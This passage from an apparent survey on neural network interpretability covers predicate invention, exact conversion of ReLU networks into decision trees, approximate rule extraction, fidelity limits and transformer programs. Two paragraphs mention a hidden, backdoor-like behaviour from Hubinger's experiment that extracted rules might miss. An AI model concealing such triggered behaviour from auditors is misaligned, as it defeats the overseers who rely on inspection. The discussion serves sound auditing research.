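The researchers analysed results from 144 people, of whom 40 learned from feedback alone, 62 also got the models' explanations, and 42 got short explanations written by experts. Participants then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those with the experts' explanations chose better circuit tests, but those with the models' explanations did not.

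The language models used as judges had preferred the longer explanations to hand-made templates like those in earlier teaching studies. The models that wrote the explanations and those that judged them were from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better. But scores from a language model are a poor substitute for testing people, and automated simulatability has the same problem.

### Where the predicates come from

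People have to supply a system with predicates in which the rule can be written. For example, a system can learn "grandparent" from facts about fathers and mothers, but not from a list of birthdays. Supplying many more predicates than necessary makes the search much larger. Predicate invention helps, but new predicates have to be built from those the system already has. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADVENT* that existing methods also need human guidance, such as templates for Metagol's clauses or declarations of the kinds of predicate that Popper may invent.

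The system uses a language model to propose the missing predicates. Given a few positive and negative examples, the model writes definitions in Prolog. Prolog runs each definition and outputs which examples it fits, and the model gets up to three attempts. Aleph, an older inductive logic programming system, then learns a rule with the new predicates.

Yu and colleagues tested this on nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the language models would not rely on what they knew about poker. Each card became a car, with its suit shown as a shape and its rank as a load number. Averaged over seven language models, the system found the correct rule in 80% of trials. The success rate was 58% without Prolog's checks and 73% when the models criticised their own definitions instead. It fell to 67% when the system did not reuse predicates from earlier hands.

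Aleph on its own learned none of the nine hands from the same representation, but it learned six when each card had a fixed position. The comparison favors the language models because Aleph cannot invent predicates. When asked, the models identified the disguised data as a train puzzle, but their knowledge of poker could still have influenced which patterns they looked for. Poker hands also have short, exact definitions, which many real concepts lack.

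The models also give their predicates readable names, such as "same_color". Prolog checks what a definition does on the examples, but not whether its name is right. A wrong name could be worse than a meaningless one like "p1", because people would have no reason to check the definition.

### Errors, numbers and images

Suppose the examples wrongly list Jake, Bob's great-grandfather, as his grandparent. A system whose program must entail every positive example might add the clause "grandparent(X, Y) if grandparent(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)". The program would then count all great-grandparents and more distant ancestors as grandparents.

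One solution is to accept some errors in exchange for a shorter program, as in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022). In a simple version, the system adds the number of literals in a program to the number of examples the program gets wrong, and picks the program with the lowest total. The seven-literal program with one error scores 8. Adding the three-literal clause removes the error but raises the score to 10, so the system keeps the shorter program and ignores the bad record.

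*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) overstated the problem, even for its time, when it called the inability to handle noisy data the main disadvantage of traditional inductive logic programming. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) showed that a system called ILASP3 could learn the same problems despite wrong labels. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) introduced a different way of weighing a program's length against its fit. This method matched a leading one on noisy data and predicted better overall, especially with few or unbalanced examples.

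Numbers are hard to handle because a threshold can take infinitely many values, while the search builds programs from a finite list of symbols. The loan tree's learner only had to try midpoints between neighbouring incomes. A system that searches over whole programs has to consider thresholds in combination with the other parts of the program, so each threshold it allows makes the search larger.

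Images and sensor readings are harder to learn from because they do not come as facts about named objects. A neural network can detect the objects first, but its mistakes then become false background facts. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) notes that such mistakes could make Aleph and Popper return a wrong program or none. It replaces Popper's yes-or-no test with one that uses the probabilities attached to the detections.

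Turning raw input into symbols that a reasoning procedure can use is called the symbol grounding problem, and researchers are still working on it. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) approaches it with neural networks that learn rules from images. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses a separate mechanism to turn each state of a robot's surroundings into facts, from which Popper learns rules for picking up and placing objects. The rules can explain why the robot put a block on the table, given the facts it had. If one of those facts was wrong because a detector mistook a shadow for a block, the explanation for that mistake lies in the detector.

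## Exact conversion of a neural network into a decision tree

A tree that tests income minus debt can match the one-unit loan network exactly. Many larger neural networks can also be converted into trees that test weighted sums like this one and give the same output as the network on every input. Such a tree has perfect fidelity, but it may be far too large to build, and people may not understand even a small one.

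### From on and off to yes and no

The conversion works for networks with piecewise linear units, whose output forms straight segments when plotted against the weighted sum of their inputs. The most common kind is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If the weighted sum plus the unit's offset is above zero, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

Suppose the bank has a network with two hidden units, meaning units between the inputs and the output:

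- The *margin unit* has the sum income − debt − 10.
- The *total unit* has the sum income + debt − 65.
- The network's output is the margin unit's output, minus half the total unit's output, minus 15. The bank approves the loan if the result is above zero.

Hana earns 60 and owes 20, so the two sums are 30 and 15. Both units are on, and the output is 30 − 7.5 − 15 = 7.5, which is an approval. The network also classifies the other seven past applicants correctly.

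The margin unit is on when income exceeds debt by more than 10, and the total unit is on when income and debt add up to more than 65. These are yes/no tests on the applicant. Once we know both answers, we can replace each unit with its sum if it is on and with zero if it is off, which leaves a single linear function of income and debt.

| Margin unit | Total unit | Network's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
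| off | off | −15 | refuse |
| off | on | 17.5 − 0.5 × income − 0.5 × debt | refuse (always below −15 here) |
| on | off | income − debt − 25 | approve if income − debt is above 25 |
| on | on | 0.5 × income − 1.5 × debt + 7.5 | approve if income is above 3 × debt − 15 |

This table is a decision tree with the margin test at the root, the total test below it and a linear function at each of the four leaves. Two of the leaves need one more test to turn the function's output into a decision. An applicant's *activation pattern* is the record of which units are on or off, and all inputs that share a pattern form a *linear region*.

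Deeper networks work the same way. A unit in the second hidden layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs. Once we know the first layer's pattern, those outputs are linear functions of the applicant's features, so the second-layer unit's sum is one too, and whether it is on is another yes/no test on the features. The test depends on the branch, just as the final test in the table compares income with debt + 25 in one branch and with 3 × debt − 15 in another. In matrix notation, a network with two hidden layers computes

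W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x

where x is the input (with an extra entry of 1 to carry the offsets) and the W matrices hold the weights. Each A matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The weights no longer change after training, so the activation pattern determines the whole product, which is a single matrix applied to x.

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) turned this into an algorithm called EC-DT. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extended the argument to recurrent networks and to "any activation function". But a smooth curve has no straight pieces, so a single unit with a smooth activation function would need infinitely many branches, and Aytekin concedes that this may not be useful. The argument doesn't carry over directly to language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend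 on the input, so the output isn't a linear function of the input even when we know the state of every unit.

### Paths that no input can take

A network with *d* hidden units has 2ᵈ conceivable activation patterns, but some can't occur because their conditions contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. One of its four patterns is impossible. For instance, if one unit's sum is the first bit minus the second and the other's is the second minus the first, the two sums can't both be above zero.

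The tests of EC-DT covered 20 problems, from recognising forged banknotes to steering a simulated sheepdog. The networks had two hidden layers of five units, which allows 1,024 patterns of active and inactive units. After contradictory rules were removed and some standard pruning was applied, the trees averaged about 46 rules for the banknote networks and about 10 for those trained on a thyroid data set. On all 20 problems, the trees agreed with their networks on every test case. Ordinary trees fitted to the banknote networks' outputs had only about 12 rules, but they agreed with the networks in only 98.9% of cases.

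Aytekin's clearest example is a network with one input, *x*, trained to output *x*². It has two hidden layers of two units, so the full tree has 16 leaves. One branch tests whether *x* is below 0.32 after already establishing that it is below −1.16, so the second test can have only one result. After removing redundant tests like this, Aytekin is left with five leaves:

| Input | Network's output |
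|---|---|
| *x* below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| *x* above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

This is a complete description of the network. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that *x* and −*x* have the same square. The outer two pieces continue forever as straight lines, so the errors grow outside the training range of −2.5 to 2.5. At *x* = 10, for example, the output is about 32 instead of 100. A square is never negative, but the table shows that the output is negative for some inputs near zero, which testing a handful of inputs could easily miss.

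The five-leaf tree also does less arithmetic than the network, about two additions or multiplications per input compared with 16, because it skips every branch the input doesn't take.

### How large the tree gets

Removing impossible paths is essential for larger networks. Aytekin notes that without this step, a first layer with 64 filters (his word for units) would alone produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

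Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid building most of these branches. Before adding a split, their algorithm uses linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to check whether any input could reach each side. If only one side is reachable, it doesn't split. They prove that the resulting tree matches the network on all inputs. They also prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree's size grows at most polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

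This seems to contradict the exponential count, but the two results fit together once we take the number of inputs into account. Each unit in the first layer divides the space of possible inputs along a straight boundary. With two inputs the boundaries are lines on a plane, and three lines can divide a plane into at most seven parts, not eight. In general, *N* units and *n* inputs give at most

C(*N*, 0) + C(*N*, 1) + … + C(*N*, *n*)

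regions, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *N* units. For 64 units, the maximum depends on the number of inputs as follows:

| Inputs | Most regions that 64 first-layer units can create |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 679,121 |
| 10 | about 184 billion |
| 64 or more | 2⁶⁴ |

Doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the maximum with two inputs, but multiplies it by about a thousand with ten inputs once the layer is wide enough. The bound is polynomial in the width, with the number of inputs in the exponent. Each further layer can split every region again, so the exponent also grows with depth. The bound is therefore useful for a controller that reads a few sensors, but not for a network that reads an image with thousands of pixels. Chang and colleagues tested their method on controllers with two and four inputs.

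These are maximums, and trained networks may have far fewer regions. Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, cite a 2019 result by Hanin and Rolnick that in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows linearly, not exponentially. This suggests that extra layers usually add fewer regions than they could. But it doesn't remove the problem of many inputs. A line crosses each of a layer's 64 flat boundaries at most once, so it passes through at most 65 regions even if the layer creates billions.

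### Building only the branches that the data reach

A tree can be much smaller if it covers only the activation patterns that actually occur in a data set. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, do this with an algorithm called RENTT. It has three steps, which it repeats for each layer:

1. Run the training samples through the network and record which units are on for each sample.
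2. Create a node for each pattern that occurs, and none for the others.
3. Multiply the weights along each pattern to get the linear function that the next tests use.

A tree built from 1,000 samples then has at most 1,000 leaves, however many units the network has.

Monke and colleagues timed RENTT against EC-DT on three small data sets while varying the number of hidden units, then fitted curves to the results for their larger networks. RENTT's running time grew roughly as the number of units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. Doubling the number of units would therefore increase memory use three- to fourfold. EC-DT's running time grew as about the nineteenth power of the number of units.

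Extrapolating RENTT's fitted curves to 10,000 hidden units gives a running time of 3 to 30 minutes and memory use of 31 to 630 GB. The test computer had 96 GB, so it couldn't have run the upper end of that range. RENTT stays manageable because a limited number of samples can reach only a limited number of branches, so the fitted growth doesn't show that the complete trees of large networks are small.

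In the loan network, Ben has both units off, five of the eight past applicants have only the margin unit on, and Gus and Hana have both on. Nobody has only the total unit on, so RENTT would leave out the leaf for that pattern. Suppose somebody who earns 45 and owes 40 then applies. Her margin is 5 and her total is 85, so only the total unit is on. The network's output is a refusal, but the tree has no path for her.

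Monke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that one could add the missing path when an input needs it, but that this requires keeping the original network in memory. One could also remove only the patterns that no input can produce, as Chang and colleagues do, but this takes much more time and memory. The tree RENTT produces is therefore exact on the samples used to build it and on any new input that follows an existing path through all its tests, but it is not a complete replacement for the network.

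A RENTT tree has no path for an unfamiliar activation pattern, but it can flag the pattern if it keeps the tests that all the training samples passed. This is better than giving a wrong answer, which rules fitted to a network's outputs can do because they usually cover every input. Aytekin suggests treating inputs with unfamiliar patterns as invalid where the application permits it. If a network had a hidden behaviour like the one in Hubinger's experiment, and that behaviour used a pattern absent from the samples, the tree would at least not misrepresent it. But the tree wouldn't show what the behaviour was, and a large network might produce unfamiliar patterns so often that the warning would be useless.

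### Parity and the choice of tests

Exact trees can be compact because their tests can combine features. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. XOR is parity for two bits.

To compute parity, a tree that tests one bit at a time must test every bit on every path, because flipping any untested bit would change the answer. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, or more than a million leaves for 20 bits. Kumano and Akutsu use parity to show that networks can represent some functions with far fewer nodes than such trees can. Their network needs only about as many units as there are bits. Each first-layer unit tests whether the number of ones is above a certain value, and the next layer combines the results.

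The results of these tests depend on each other, since a string with more than five ones also has more than four. Only *n* + 1 combinations are possible, one for each number of ones from 0 to *n*. A tree that can test sums of bits therefore needs only *n* + 1 leaves, or 21 for 20 bits. If it starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, it needs at most five tests for any 20-bit string.

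This small tree is also easy to understand, because "more than five ones" is a familiar kind of statement. The tree gives every bit the same weight, but a trained network usually weights features differently, and there may be no word for the weighted sum.

### What an exact tree explains

Aytekin argues that the conversion gives a better understanding of neural networks and helps address their black-box nature. His evidence comes from two toy networks, the one for *x*² and one that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. The second network's tree first tests whether −0.98*x* − 0.49*y* + 0.95 is above zero. Few people would find that test meaningful by itself, but because the network has only two inputs, he can draw the regions and colour them in. The picture shows that some regions contain no training points, so the network's outputs there are extrapolation.

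No such picture can be drawn for a network with 30 inputs. Suppose it has one hidden layer of 100 units and one output. A path through its full tree has up to 100 tests, each with 30 weights and an offset, so explaining one decision can take 3,100 numbers. A path that long would list almost all of the network's 3,201 parameters, plus which units were on.

Many of those tests may be unnecessary for a particular decision, as in ordinary trees. But methods that find short reasons in time proportional to a tree's size help little if the tree is exponentially larger than the network.

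Monke and colleagues describe their trees as "too complex to understand" and instead use the linear function at each leaf to score the importance of features. For Ines, who earns 37 and owes 10, the two-unit loan network's output is income − debt − 25, so an extra thousand dollars of income raises the output by one and an extra thousand of debt lowers it by one. These scores are exact as long as she stays in the same linear region. The tree also gives the boundaries of that region, which a purely local approximation does not.

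Monke and colleagues compared these scores with those from LIME and SHAP and found large differences, which they present as failures of the older methods. The differences arise partly because the methods define "importance" differently. For a network that had learned the absolute value of a number, SHAP's scores differed from the exact ones only by a constant, because SHAP measures each feature's effect relative to the average output rather than to zero. Monke and colleagues mention this difference in baselines but still count it as error. Their exact scores are useful for checking other methods, but someone asking why Ines did better than a typical applicant may reasonably prefer SHAP's baseline. Monke and colleagues did not test whether people find the exact scores helpful, and they suggest a user study.

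The clearest benefit so far is for programs that check other programs, because they can handle long sums. Chang and colleagues converted neural network controllers for two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Each conversion took less than a minute. They then used a solver to check, for instance, that the car would reach the top from every starting position in a given range, which no number of trial runs could establish. Using the tree instead of the network made checking up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. Those speedups were for checks that covered the motion in short stages. When they tried to check the pole's whole motion at once, neither the networks nor the trees gave an answer within 60,000 seconds for motions longer than ten time steps.

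## Approximate rules fitted to a network's behaviour

An exact tree can be too large to build, let alone read. Most rule extraction therefore aims for a description that agrees with the network on most inputs and is short enough for a person to use. These approximate rules can be useful, but a high fidelity score doesn't show which inputs the rules get wrong.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

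*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, which covers 89 papers going back to 1988, describes three families of methods:

- *Decompositional* methods read the weights. They find rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules that lead from inputs to outputs.
- *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to the results.
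- *Eclectic* methods are a mixture. They examine the units but produce rules that go straight from inputs to outputs.

A pedagogical method works on any model that can be run, while a decompositional method usually needs a particular kind of network. Most of the methods in the review suit only networks with few layers.

### Counting conditions in a single unit

Suppose one unit in a bank's network has six yes/no inputs and is on when its weighted sum is above 3.

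| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| steady job | 2.1 |
| guarantor | 2.0 |
| savings | 1.9 |
| applied online | 0.2 |
| applied on a weekday | 0.1 |
| earlier default | −2.0 |

A simple decompositional method searches for sets of input values that keep the sum above 3 whatever the other inputs are. It finds four rules here. The unit is on if the applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, or if she has any two of those and no earlier default.

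Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that lists like this often hide a simpler pattern. All four rules amount to "at least three of these four conditions hold: job, savings, guarantor, no earlier default". They call this an M-of-N rule. The "at least 11 of the 21" rule that summed up a whole forest is another example. Their algorithm looks for such patterns directly, in six steps:

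1. Group inputs with similar weights. Here 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 form one group, 0.2 and 0.1 form another, and −2.0 is on its own.
2. Give every input in a group the group's average weight, which makes the weights 2.0, 0.15 and −2.0.
3. Remove groups that don't matter. The large weights can add up to −2, 0, 2, 4 or 6. The two small ones add at most 0.3, which can't lift a total of 2 above 3, so they go.
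4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit is on. In this example 3 still works.
5. Write the unit as a rule with weights: twice the number of good signs (job, savings, guarantor), minus two for an earlier default, must be above 3.
6. Simplify the rule to "at least three of the four" by removing the weights.

The result matches the unit on all 64 combinations of inputs. But suppose the unit had eight minor inputs rather than two, each with a weight of 0.15. Together they could add 1.2, enough to turn the unit on for somebody who meets only two of the four conditions. The third step also removes a group if no training example depends on it, so the rule might leave these inputs out and be wrong about that person. Towell and Shavlik say that errors in extracted rules generally come from small weights adding up in this way.

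Their method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that training doesn't change what a unit stands for. The second assumption was plausible because they had built their networks from rules about molecular biology, so each unit started out with a name. On two real problems, the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks. A search for ordinary rules, without M-of-N, produced about 300 rules for each problem. If a network starts from random weights, its hidden units have no names, so even a short rule about one of them may mean nothing to a reader.

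### Rules for one layer at a time

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced in 2016, extends the decompositional approach to networks with several hidden layers. It first fits a decision tree that predicts the network's decision from the activity of the last hidden layer. It then fits further trees to predict each test in that tree, such as whether a unit's output is above some value, from the layer before. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs, then substitutes each set of rules into the next and deletes conditions that are redundant or contradict each other.

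The bank's network with a margin unit and a total unit shows how this works. Among the eight past applicants, the margin unit's output is at least 20 for the four the network approves and at most 15 for the others. The first tree therefore needs only one test, whether the margin unit's output is above 17.5. The next tree predicts the result of that test from income and debt. It splits on income at 35 and debt at 25, so the final rule is "approve if income is at least 35 and debt is below 25".

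This is the two-split loan tree again. As with the one-unit network, it replaces a slanted boundary with a corner, and it is wrong about roughly 12% of evenly spread new applicants. In a deeper network, each layer can add errors of this kind, and substituting one set of rules into another can multiply the number of rules. Recent attempts to convert attention networks block by block face a similar problem.

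### TREPAN and the use of invented examples

An ordinary tree learner has less data at each step down the tree. In the loan tree, only Gus has an income of at least 35 and a debt of at least 25, so the records can't show whether that group needs another split. But someone with a trained network can invent more applicants of this kind and see how the network classifies them.

TREPAN, the algorithm that Craven and Shavlik used to extract their trees, considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a split. If only five real applicants reach a point in the tree, it generates 995 more that satisfy all the tests above that point and labels them with the network's outputs. Each test can be an M-of-N condition.

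TREPAN next splits the leaf where a split could most increase the tree's fidelity to the network. To find it, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04, so it is split before a leaf that 5% of inputs reach, with 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02. A leaf becomes final when TREPAN estimates with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same output from the network. Otherwise TREPAN keeps splitting until the tree reaches its maximum size.

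| Data set | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: ordinary tree | Accuracy: TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Tests: ordinary tree | Tests: TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| voting records | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

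The TREPAN trees were more accurate than trees fitted to the data directly, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, but an M-of-N test takes longer to read than an ordinary one. These results are from 1995 and cover networks with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer.

One weakness of TREPAN is that it can generate people who couldn't exist, because it samples each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. It can then use some of its limited number of tests to describe how the network classifies these people.

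### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state after each symbol. Sequences can have any length, so a *finite automaton* suits them better than a tree over a fixed list of features. It has a fixed number of states, a table that gives the next state for each symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts the sequence. For example, two states are enough to accept exactly the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. An "a" switches the automaton to the other state, and a "b" leaves it where it is.

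*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies an older algorithm called L\*, which learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the network accepts a particular string by running the network on it. Suppose the network accepts the empty string, rejects "a" and accepts "aa". The empty string and "a" must then lead to different states. If, in every query so far, adding symbols to "aa" has given the same result as adding them to the empty string, L\* assumes that "aa" and the empty string lead to the same state and proposes an automaton with two states.

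An *equivalence query* asks whether the proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network, and requests a counterexample if not. There are infinitely many strings, so the network can't be run on all of them, and Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer instead. They divide the network's possible internal states into a few regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a second, cruder automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to revise the proposal. If the cruder one is wrong, the method divides the regions more finely. The process stops when the two automata agree, although both could still be wrong about the same string. The method isn't purely pedagogical, because it uses the network's internal states.

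A set of strings is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. Strings of balanced brackets, such as "(())", aren't regular. An automaton must track how many brackets are open, so it needs more states for each extra level of nesting, and the nesting has no limit. If a network has learned to count brackets well, L\* will propose an automaton that is correct up to a certain depth, receive a deeper string as a counterexample, and propose a larger automaton. This can continue until somebody stops it. The last automaton may have perfect fidelity on a test set of shallow strings and still lack the general rule, which is easy to write as a recursive logic program.

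### Results from 2026

Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 extract a symbolic description from a trained network. The number of these studies has levelled off, with 37 from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to June 2025. More researchers now build symbols into the network itself. The review finds that rule lists and small trees often match the network's outputs closely on tabular data. On images, they become too large to read or cover only a small range of inputs. Short rule sets tend to miss unusual cases.

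*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extracts Prolog programs from networks trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that bring reward over time. The method records which action the network ranks highest in each situation, then builds an ordered list of clauses in which the first clause that applies determines the action.

One of his tasks requires an agent to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It has only 16,944 possible states, so he could record the network's preferred action in all of them. For each of 15 fully trained networks, a program with six clauses always reached the goal and earned slightly more reward than the network.

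For 15 networks whose training he had cut short, he added a stage that edits the program and keeps only edits that increase the reward. The edited programs reached the best possible reward in 14 of 15 cases (the abstract says all 15), but agreed with their networks only about 71% of the time. He describes them as repaired programs rather than faithful copies, so they are of little use for explaining the networks.

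In a related task, programs derived from networks trained on an 8-by-8 grid had a median of nine clauses and did about as well as the networks on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids. Trees that tested absolute positions, such as whether the agent was in column 5 or higher, had more than 350 leaves and earned no reward on grids of a different size. Trees that used the programs' relational features did as well as the programs on the new grids. The choice of features therefore mattered more than the choice of Prolog, and Garrido-Merchán supplied the features by hand. One predicate finds the shortest path to an object, which keeps the clauses short because they leave out most of the computation.

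*J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from language models that have been fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. Rules with 16 variables agreed with the model on at least 90% of new texts in three tasks, including detecting toxic comments. For film reviews, the rules needed 32 variables to reach 90.2%. This is a big advance on networks with 40 hidden units, but sorting texts into two classes is much simpler than writing them. And because the variables are readings from the model's intermediate layers, even a short list of them may be hard to understand.

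### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose a bank's network refuses everybody from one district and otherwise follows the two-split loan tree. Of 1,000 applicants, 80 live in the district, and 30 of those would fail the income or debt test anyway. An extraction method returns the two-split tree, which doesn't mention the district. The tree approves the other 50 people, whom the network refuses, so its overall fidelity is 95%. But its fidelity within the district is 37.5%, and an auditor who relied on the tree would conclude that an applicant's address doesn't affect the network's decisions.

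Reporting fidelity separately for each leaf, as *ReasonX* (2026) does for the trees it reasons about, would help a little. If 500 applicants reach the approval leaf, its fidelity is 90%, while the refusal leaves have 100% fidelity. The auditor would learn that the tree approves some people whom the network refuses, but not what those people have in common.

Suppose a second method returns "refuse anyone from the district, and refuse anyone whose income is below 35". This rule set includes the district but omits the debt test. If 50 people outside the district have high enough incomes but too much debt, it also has a fidelity of 95%. One description implies that the bank ignores addresses and the other implies that it ignores debt, but fidelity gives no reason to prefer either.

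Even two descriptions with 100% fidelity can conflict. If everyone in the district uses the same branch, and nobody else does, "refuse people from the district" and "refuse customers of that branch" fit the records equally well. The network's decision on an invented applicant who lives in the district but uses another branch would show which description is right. TREPAN has an advantage here because it draws features separately, which produces such applicants even though the records contain none.

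Rules that disagree with a network in a small share of cases can also perform much worse than it when decisions follow one another. Garrido-Merchán tested programs that balance a pole on a moving cart. A nine-clause program agreed with the network on about 90% of states but scored only about 210, compared with the network's 490, because its small errors accumulated. A program with about 34 clauses scored 473.

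He also proves a limit on how much reward a program can lose by disagreeing with its network. The loss is at most

2*R*ε / (1 − γ)²

where *R* is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, ε is the share of disagreements, weighted by how often the network visits each state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. In the key-and-door task *R* and γ are both 0.99, so 5% disagreement allows a loss of up to 990. The best possible reward in that task is about 0.81, so the guarantee is worthless. The actual difference was about 0.07, in the program's favour. He gets a much tighter limit by working out what each disagreement costs, which requires knowing where the disagreements are.

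High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the rules capture what makes a network useful, either. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate (a simpler model trained on another model's outputs) to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network closely, with a score of about 0.92, but did worse at predicting the actual costs.

One could instead require agreement on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this standard from fidelity measured on a sample, and cites Vidal and Schiffer's proof that even deciding whether a single tree always agrees with a given set of trees is NP-hard.

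### Does a surrogate explain the network?

A common objection to surrogates is that they describe a network's outputs but not how it computes them. Two programs can both add numbers below 100, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up the answer in a table. The description "it adds the numbers" has perfect fidelity to both, but only the program that carries digits could handle larger numbers. Likewise, a surrogate could match the network on every tested input while working differently, and fail to match it on new ones. It also doesn't show which part of the network an engineer would need to change.

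*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter test for networks that make predictions from tables. A rule must match the network's outputs and accuracy, and it must also specify which parts of the network are thought to produce them. The researchers then disable or flatten the other parts and check whether the rule still matches. A rule that represents each class by an average passed this test for TabICL, one of the networks they studied. The test can't be applied to a rule fitted only to outputs, because such a rule doesn't specify any parts of the network.

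The usual reply is that many people only need to know what the network outputs. A loan applicant may want to know whether paying off some debt would get her approved, and a regulator may want to know whether the bank treats two districts differently. A rule that gave the network's decision for every possible applicant would answer both questions, even if the network decided in a completely different way.

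The reply is convincing when somebody has checked all the inputs that matter, as Garrido-Merchán could with 16,944 states. It is much weaker for a language model, which can receive far more inputs than anyone could test and may have a hidden behaviour like the one in Hubinger's experiment.

The objection doesn't apply if the bank replaces the network with the extracted rules, because the rules then describe exactly how it makes its decisions. The bank could also have trained a readable model from the start, but that model might be less accurate. On heart disease data, Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were almost 11 percentage points more accurate than ordinary decision trees.

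## Networks converted into or built as logic and programs

Rules fitted to a network's outputs don't describe how the network computes them. Researchers have tried to describe the computation more closely by making the network itself correspond to a program. Some compile a program into a network, some train a network under restrictions that let them read a program off its weights, and others convert an ordinary network after training. All three methods are harder to apply to language models than to the loan networks, mainly because of attention.

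### Attention and why it resists tabulation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention lets tokens exchange information. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's numbers. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that queries and keys determine which tokens the model reads from, and values determine what it copies. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again, a head can match the two occurrences of "Aunt" and copy the word that followed the first, so the model predicts "Sally". A *transformer* is a network that stacks blocks of attention heads and ordinary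 layers.

An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight. If the input has 16 possible values, a table with 16 rows can replace the multiplication. Attention multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input, so its table needs a row for every pair of values.

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) converted the multiplication of two 8-bit numbers into a logic circuit with 240 AND terms. Using this circuit for every attention product in BERT, a language model from 2018, didn't change the model's predictions on their validation and test data. But the circuit only expresses arithmetic as logic. A readable rule would have to state which tokens attend to which, and that depends on queries and keys, which contain 64 numbers each in BERT. At 8 bits per number, a query and a key have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible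 combinations, which is too many to list.

### Compiling a program into a network

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes RASP's central operation, *select*, which corresponds to attention. It applies a yes/no condition to every pair of positions and produces a grid of ones and zeros. A second operation then counts the selected positions or averages their values.

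For example, a program can count how often each number in the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2 occurs by selecting positions that hold the same number:

| Number at this position | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
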